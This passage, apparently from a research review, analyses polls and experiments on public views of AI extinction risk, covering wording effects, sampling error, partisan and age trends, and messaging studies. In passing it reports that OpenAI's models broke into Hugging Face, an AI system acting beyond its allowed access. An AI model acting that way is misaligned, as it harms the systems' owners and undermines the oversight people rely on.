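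Much of the drop from 44% to 22% and then 9% probably comes from the time limit. YouGov did not set one, so its respondents could consider any future date. The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", so people with slight worries could choose that without being counted among those who consider extinction likely.

The 4% means something else. Respondents had to choose a single cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI might well kill everyone, but that a nuclear war is more likely to do it first, would not appear in the 4% at all. It is a poor estimate of how many people believe in the risk and a reasonable one of how many put it above every other danger. (A pandemic did little better, at 8%, three years after the start of a real one.)

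Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about negative effects of AI of any kind. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. In the same month, nearly half the country told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. These answers are compatible if people who say they are "concerned" often mean only that extinction would be bad and they can't rule it out.

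Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Politico's 2026 figure was almost the same, at 63%, but Reuters' question was about whether a threat to civilisation was possible, while Politico's was about how great the risk to humanity was. The match may well be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that opinion stayed the same through three years of AI progress.

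### What happens when a poll names the danger

YouGov's April 2023 figure came from its second poll on the question. In the first, of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and then about a pause in AI development, before asking about extinction. The question about a pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press suggested that this primed people to be afraid.

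YouGov therefore ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens that put the question in a very different context. It dropped the item on superhuman intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. The new poll first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million. It then listed AI among nine possible causes, asked how likely each was, and asked about concern only if people had not called that cause impossible. Concern about AI barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll.

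So the earlier questions had probably not created the concern. But both polls still had to mention AI, and that alone can prompt concern. YouGov's results show how much naming a cause can matter. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Then 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 46% about AI. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should be worried that humanity will end. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed scenario more probable than the general one that contains it. People may also feel less concern about the end of humanity until they have a specific cause to picture.

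A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some people apparently express concern about whatever a pollster asks about. The figure for AI was 46%, 21 points higher than for aliens, so much of the concern about AI must be more specific than that. But 46% is almost certainly higher than the share of people who were worried about AI before YouGov asked.

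Fewer people pick any given threat when a poll limits how many they can choose. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Of these, 55% picked nuclear war, 16% picked robots or AI, and 2% picked an alien invasion.

A drawback of this format is that picking one cause leaves less room for others. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% to 12%). In the ABC poll 14 months later, where respondents rated extinction from AI on its own, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. Part of the reversal may reflect a real change in opinion, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their three picks on climate change in 2025, compared with 12% of Republicans, who had more room left for AI. In the Politico poll, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least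 a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) shows that 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain.

### Asking without mentioning AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks Americans to list, without prompting, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. An answer that mentions AI, robots or computers counts as awareness, but one that mentions only "technology" does not. It reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

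This is the best evidence that the idea has spread, because the question doesn't prompt people to think of AI. But it measures whether people connect AI with extinction, not how probable they think it is. Someone who gives climate change a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 0.1% chance might still list AI third. It can also miss people who take the risk from AI seriously but think first of nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid.

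Each survey was also small; the Observatory reports a sample of 300. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.34 and n = 300, the margin is about 5.4 percentage points, so the true share in August could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 39%.

The difference between two surveys is subject to the errors of both. If the December survey also had 300 respondents, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300), or about 7 points. The plausible range for the 10-point rise is therefore about 3 to 17 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but its size is very uncertain. If the earlier surveys were also that size, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15% between 2023 and 2024, but not the rise from 7% to 34%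 over the whole period.

The Observatory tentatively suggests that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. In the point estimates, the share grew by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. But the data can't exclude a true rise of only 3 points since December, which would mean that growth had not sped up.

The formula also assumes that the Observatory drew its respondents at random from the population, which may be a larger problem, because they came from Prolific, an online service whose members take part in studies for pay. People who earn money that way probably spend more time online than most and may hear more about AI. If that bias stayed the same, the trend would still be roughly right even though the level was wrong, but if Prolific's membership has changed since 2022, the trend could be wrong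 too. The Observatory says that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

A comparison with YouGov gives some reason to suspect that the Observatory's US figure is too high. In August 2025, 16% of Americans picked AI from YouGov's list, and four months later 24% wrote it down for the Observatory, even though fewer people should think of AI unaided than pick it from a list. The number of answers could explain some of the difference, because the Observatory asked for three causes and YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. News in the intervening months may also have raised the later figure. But we would also expect this difference if the Observatory's respondents, who were recruited on Prolific, are more aware of AI than other Americans.

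In Britain, as expected, fewer people named AI in answer to an open question than picked it from a list. Rethink Priorities put nearly the same open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, also on Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% would name AI, while about 17% had picked it from a YouGov list in 2023. Open questions do not lower every answer, since 58% named climate change unprompted and 38% picked it from the list. Either many British people find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody suggests it, or they had already thought of it and felt silly writing it down.

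### Random samples and volunteers

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. One is to draw a probability sample, selecting people at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of being included. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers. Ipsos, for the ABC poll, used a standing online panel recruited mostly by writing to random addresses. The other way is to use an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more heavily than others, until the sample resembles the country in age, education and other traits. YouGov works this way. Public First interviewed its respondents online, which is compatible with either method.

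Weighting can correct for having too few old people, but not for how people who join survey panels differ from others of the same age, or for members who click through the questions to collect the payment. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%.

Careless answers distort rare beliefs most. If one respondent in ten agrees with everything, a belief that 3% of people really hold will appear to have nearly 13% support, while one that 50% hold will appear to have only 55%. This is a reason to distrust extreme answers about AI in particular, such as those of the 17% who told Public First that the destruction of humanity was almost certain.

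A published margin of error accounts for none of this, and it may not even account for weighting. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, the most heavily weighted respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as the least. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives a margin of at most 2.9 points for 1,128 people, but YouGov published 3.8 because uneven weights make a sample less informative. Public First's margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people matches the simple formula and is probably too small, since YouGov published 2.5 for the CBS poll, which was almost the same size. The ABC poll's margin is 2 points, but The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes that Ipsos asked only half the sample several of the questions, and the margin for those is 2.8. Differences of this size matter when comparing 33% with 37%, but hardly at all when comparing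 33% with 73%.

### Agreement and guesswork

Some respondents tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, which survey researchers call agreement bias. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant both answers, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome, but agreement bias could produce the same pattern. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

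The bias is a bigger problem for agree-or-disagree questions, such as the one YouGov asked in 2023 about the Statement on AI Risk, than for the four polls in the table, which asked people to choose a level of concern, risk or likelihood. Still, a question that begins "How concerned are you" implies that there is something to be concerned about. A pollster could measure the effect by asking a random half of the sample how confident they are that humanity will survive AI.

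Many people must also be forming their opinions as they answer. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on whether AI might threaten human survival, though specialists have argued about this for decades. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that people may answer such unfamiliar questions with "pseudo-opinions", which they make up on the spot and might not give again.

Answers given as probabilities seem especially hard to interpret. In one Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 15%, three times the median AI researcher's estimate from 2023, but the most common answer was about 1%. Existential Risk Observatory also asked for probabilities and found that many people would "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk.

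Embarrassment can also affect the answers, and it is hard to say in which direction. Respondents might play down a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. Rethink Priorities looked for this in 2023 by asking people what percentage of other Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% gave that answer themselves. The gap could mean that some people were hiding their own belief, or equally that they overestimated how frightened others were.

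## How attitudes to AI have changed, and how they differ by party, age and country

Poor wording matters less for measuring change when a pollster repeats the same question, because it should distort each year's answers in much the same way. The longest-running questions are about AI in general, so they can show whether Americans have become more negative about the technology but not whether more of them fear extinction.

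### Trends since 2021

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the results, grouping independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | All adults: more concerned | All adults: more excited | Republicans: more concerned | Democrats: more concerned |
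|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT became popular around then, which is the obvious explanation. (In 2021 Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser points out, but concern was almost the same a year later, so the wording probably made little difference.)

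Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. But the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If hearing about AI made people more concerned on balance, concern should have kept rising.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Another 52% in the latest survey thought it did equal amounts of harm and good. It is unclear why opinion improved between 2023 and 2025 in Gallup's surveys but not in Pew's. Perhaps some people came to think AI was less harmful to society while remaining uneasy about having it in their own lives.

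By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, an undated think-tank essay, reports that the share of voters who feel worried by AI has fallen over three years to about four in ten. It also reports that voters were almost evenly split on whether AI would be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%).

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year. The Quinnipiac University Poll set no time limit and found the largest rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs, but that share has also grown. In the same Quinnipiac polls, the share of employed people who worried that AI might make their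 own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar rise in Gallup's polling, of seven points to 27%.

People's overall opinion of AI also combines very different expectations for different areas of life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). Expectations were worst for personal privacy, with 6% positive and 69% negative.

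### How much the autumn's news changed

Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. Because most of the respondents were the same, a difference between the two surveys is unlikely to come from a change in who was sampled. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change that could easily be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a shift in opinion when there was one.

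The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, whereas perfectly stable views would produce a correlation of 1. A fair number of people must have changed their answers, but these changes largely cancelled out in the totals.

Annenberg's second survey ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the Quinnipiac University Poll is more useful for judging the effect of later events. It asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the launch of Astra, and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. In the poll released in September, after those events, it was 53%. The share answering "more good" was 34% in both 2026 polls. The March poll had a margin of error of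 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between them is about 4.7 points, so the share answering "more harm" might have risen by up to 3 points or fallen by up to 7.

People may still have paid attention to the news. Someone who has just heard that AI might kill everyone within ten years could still think it will do more good than harm in their daily life until then. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure on human survival to compare with September's 73%, so fear of extinction could have grown without showing up in this trend.

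Two other polls suggest that concern about AI rose somewhat in September. The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. But with samples of about 1,277 people, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the rise from August may be sampling error. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a clearer increase. YouGov asked people how serious AI's risks were from 18 to 21 September, soon after the warnings. News about a dangerous incident could well change answers to that question more than answers about daily life.

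Two polls with similar results can't show whether the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast rose, fell or stayed the same between February and October. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, before any of the year's main incidents. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The results are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly".

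### Democrats and Republicans

Overall concern about AI has stayed flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, but it rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. Democrats had been less worried than Republicans and are now more worried. The share of Democrats who expect job losses also rose, from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans hardly changed (70% and 68%).

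Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderates in either party.

This is roughly what we would expect from elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures about what to think. Few voters have time to assess a technical dispute, so many adopt the view of a politician they trust. They have to hear the cue and accept it, and committed partisans are the most likely to do both. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Bernie Sanders, a senator allied with the Democrats, has called for federal action.

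The pattern does not prove that cues from politicians caused the change. Republican concern had already dropped four points by 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Republicans also hear conflicting messages, since Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, wants federal action too. The AP-NORC poll found that Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm from AI, and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with China. As data centres and the race with China became bigger stories, the same news could have pushed the two groups apart even without cues from politicians.

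Data centres are also the best evidence that politicians' cues have a limited effect on public opinion. Between Annenberg's two surveys, Republican opposition to building them nearby rose from 39% to 54%, even though Trump wants AI developed fast. Democratic opposition rose slightly less, from 57% to 69%. People may rely less on politicians' guidance when they can picture a data centre near their home.

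How far apart the parties are depends heavily on the question.

| Answer, pollster and date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News, October) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
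| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The gap between the parties is widest when people are asked how strongly they feel or whether the government should do more. Most Republicans share the concern but feel it less intensely. Offering a middle answer also seems to narrow the gap. Pew and Annenberg offered one, but in the poll ABC News reported, nearly everyone chose "good" or "bad", and undecided Republicans may have leaned towards "good". Some of the variation between polls arises because Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as partisans.

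The parties were 16 points apart on extinction in the ABC poll, but Politico's pollster found Harris and Trump voters equally likely to think the destruction of humanity almost certain. That belief may be unrelated to party. Alternatively, many of those answers may have come from careless respondents, who are probably about as numerous on both sides and would hide a difference among everyone else.

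In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each thought neither party was. Party leaders could therefore widen the partisan gap if they start to campaign on the issue.

### Young adults

Young adults in the US have gone from being less negative about AI than adults overall to being more negative. In 2023, Gallup found that 30% of people under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026 the figure for under-30s had risen to 47%, eight points above the national figure. In Pew's June survey, a majority of under-30s (55%) said for the first time that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among older people rose mainly between 2021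 and 2023, while young adults' concern kept rising.

Young adults are now the most negative age group on some poll questions about AI, but not on others. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In the ABC poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, against 53% of people aged 40 and over. But when Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were, 35% of Generation Z (the youngest adults, born from 1997) and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned.

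In February and March 2026, Gallup also asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 how they felt about AI. Over the previous year, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. Anxiety barely changed. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggests in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026) that students who have paid for four years of college now see AI overturning the industry they trained for. He calls this a working theory.

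The job market is a plausible cause of young adults' growing pessimism about AI. The share of under-30s who expect AI to cut jobs rose by 13 points in Gallup's general survey between 2025 and 2026. But in Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% of them worried about losing their own job or hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. If work explains their mood, they must be thinking mostly of careers they have not started. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health, which the job market can't easily explain.

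### Sex, income, knowledge and use

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, and in a Fox News poll, women were more likely to want slower development. Knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap, because people who said they knew a lot about AI were more concerned than others, and men were somewhat more likely to say so.

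Excitement about AI varies with income much more than concern does. In households earning over $200,000, 52% were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning under $50,000. Concern was nearly equal, at 76% and 79%. Wealthier people may expect to share in the profits, but the poll didn't test that.

People who think they know a great deal about AI have stronger feelings in both directions. Half of them were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, and they were also far more likely to be excited (44% to 12%). College graduates were likewise both more excited and more concerned than other people. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans found a version of the same thing, as described by da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*: half of graduates regularly used AI tools, and graduates were also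 the most worried about what it would do to jobs. It would be natural to conclude that understanding AI makes people fear it. But graduates tend to do office work, where AI is both useful and a possible replacement, so their occupation could produce the use and the worry separately. (Even that explanation has a problem, since white-collar and blue-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs.)

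People who use AI regularly are more positive about it than other people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. In its report on Generation Z, Gallup called frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feeling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gen Z Sentiment Toward AI Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026).

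People who dislike AI may avoid it, which could explain this pattern just as well as people coming to like AI once they try it. Annenberg's figures provide slight evidence of this avoidance. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, while pessimism rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users. That would happen if disillusioned light users stopped using AI, although the groups are small enough that the changes could plausibly be due to chance.

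Gallup's repeated surveys of young people are stronger evidence that using AI does not prevent attitudes to it from worsening. The heaviest users became less excited, less hopeful and angrier about AI within a year, while overall use grew slightly. Using AI may still make people somewhat more favourable to it than they would otherwise be, but something else must have caused the decline.

### Other countries

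*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked.

Countries differed much less in Politico's poll about the destruction of humanity. All six were rich Western countries, so the larger differences may lie outside that group. People's feelings about AI in daily life may also vary more between countries than their views on the risk of catastrophe.

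Explanations for the national differences are mostly guesses. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, and people who trust their government may expect it to control AI. Some of the gap may reflect language and answering habits rather than views of AI, because "concerned" and "excited" do not translate exactly and people in some countries choose strong answers more readily than people in others. Online polls in poorer countries also miss everyone without internet access, who may well see AI differently. Asking the same question repeatedly within each country would avoid much of this, as it does in the United States.

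### Experts and the public

AI experts disagree at least as much as the public does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of the 111 experts who answered agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It also reports that 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These experts may think the danger is real but smaller than headlines suggest.

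The answers varied by type of expert. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. A different mix of respondents could have produced a quite different majority.

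The researchers' answers can't be compared directly with polls of the public, because the two groups answered different questions. The closest comparison is between their estimates of the chance of extinction. The median American's estimate was higher, but many members of the public seem to have guessed. About 40% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, which is close to the share of Americans who choose the strongest answers about extinction. But the researchers had to give a number, while an American who tells a pollster that the risk is "high" may mean 10% or 90%.

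## What changes people's views: messages, events and the psychology of risk

Experiments are better than polls at showing what changes people's minds, because the researcher decides who reads what. In most of those published so far, reading about catastrophe made people rate the risk higher, but it is much less clear whether it makes them do anything about it.

### Why some risks frighten people more than others

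From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how new, controllable or deadly dozens of hazards seemed, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power. Dread and unfamiliarity explained most of the differences in how people rated the hazards. People dread a hazard that they can't control and that could kill many people at once. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards. Experts, who judged risk mostly by how many people each hazard was likely to kill in a year, ranked it 20th.

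By these criteria, extinction caused by AI should frighten people a great deal once they picture it, while a homework chatbot should not, because its users know it well and can close the window. This may help explain why Americans' alarm about AI's risks grew in September 2026 while their expectations for daily life showed no clear change.

People also judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Plane crashes seem more common than they are because everyone remembers a few. Nobody remembers an extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this favours news stories such as the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide reporters linked to a chatbot. When the story broke in August 2025,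 Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" and hardly any for regulation. (Search data show what made people curious, which may not be what worried them.)

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to what they already believe. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but quickly lose it. People also underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up and engage less with information that has no connection to their own lives, which might make the problem worse.

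Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, also could not reproduce one of the classic results of terror management theory. And people are willing to consider extinction when a researcher asks them to. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found, across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, that participants saw preventing extinction as a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%.

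A frightening article should make readers rate the risk higher if dread dominates, or dismiss it if avoidance does. The same reader could still have both reactions, finding one article alarming and then avoiding the next.

Most people hear about a risk from someone else. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described how this can make a risk seem larger or smaller to the public, a process they called the social amplification of risk. After an event, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each decide whether to pass the story on and what to stress. Audiences react to the version they hear, and their reactions can lead to lawsuits, new rules or falling sales, which journalists then report.

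Amplification is strongest when people take an event as a sign of worse to come. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. A train crash that kills dozens may change very little, because people think they understand trains. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like Three Mile Island, because it injured nobody and alarmed people mainly because of what a more capable system might do.

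### What reading about catastrophe does

For the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across the groups.

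People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. That is only about 6% or 7% of the scale's range, but they saw only five headlines. The June participants also answered on a ten-point scale, on which the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

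A whole article can do more, at least among people at the extremes. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, each explaining how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The frightening version covered only the risks, the hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

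The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call existential risk from AI "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found this article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

Fear was less useful for winning support for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the difference could be chance, and those readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article did best at winning support for a six-month pause in AI development. Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference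 between the articles might explain the results.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results for AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the text had changed people's views than if it had not. For safety testing, they were 37 times more probable. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure how strong the evidence of a change is, but even a small change can produce a large Bayes factor if it is consistent enough.

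The result for safety testing is less certain than the ratio suggests, because everyone answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and the later questions may have invited gloomier answers. The question about society was the same both times. People's views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change, which is surprising after a text about catastrophe, but those questions also differed before and after.

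Another 718 people in the same study read fairly neutral descriptions of AI. About half saw language that gave the systems human qualities, such as "how they think", and the rest saw plainer wording. The wording made little or no difference to their views. In a single sitting, the content of a text appears to matter much more. Critics often worry that humanlike language misleads the public, and it still might if people see it every day for years.

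The audience at the Harvard talk in March 2026 heard the arguments for about an hour, including a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised objections. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose by only about six points, to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

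Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may have been more inclined to give the answer they thought was expected. The study had no control group to help separate these explanations. Participants also reported their prior familiarity with the subject only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot might have rated it lower.

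None of these studies is conclusive alone, but their results are mostly consistent. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* also found that mass media items could raise awareness of the risk. So dread seems to predict how people respond to a warning they read to the end better than avoidance does. Avoidance could still matter earlier, when people decide whether to click, and these experiments would miss it because they recruited people to read. There isn't much sign of it on YouTube, though, where Drew Spartz's video about a chatbot did far better once its title mentioned murder.

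### How long the effects last

None of these studies reports following up with participants a week or a month later. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions the same evening. Roniger asked people whether they intended to read or talk about AI risk over the next six months. Those who had read the hopeful or frightening article were somewhat more likely to say yes, but nobody checked whether they followed through.

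Research on other subjects is mixed on how long persuasion lasts. Alan Gerber and colleagues found in 2011 that television advertisements in a Texas election had a strong effect on voters that faded within weeks. In experiments that Alexander Coppock and colleagues published in 2018, newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' policy views, and the change was still there a month later. An article about extinction is more like an opinion piece than a television advertisement, so its effect might last for a while. Unprompted awareness of extinction from AI has also kept rising in the United States, so although people may well forget individual stories, new ones seem to have more than made up for this.

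### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm even if they are sincere. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. These critics argue that attention is limited and extinction makes a better story than a biased hiring tool, so the public and legislators will neglect the harms that AI already causes, which would suit the companies responsible for them.

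Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of this argument that concerns the public. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should be less concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than a control group that read nothing. The table shows how readers' ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's. An adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Results with values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

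| Question about immediate harms | Experiment (2024) and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
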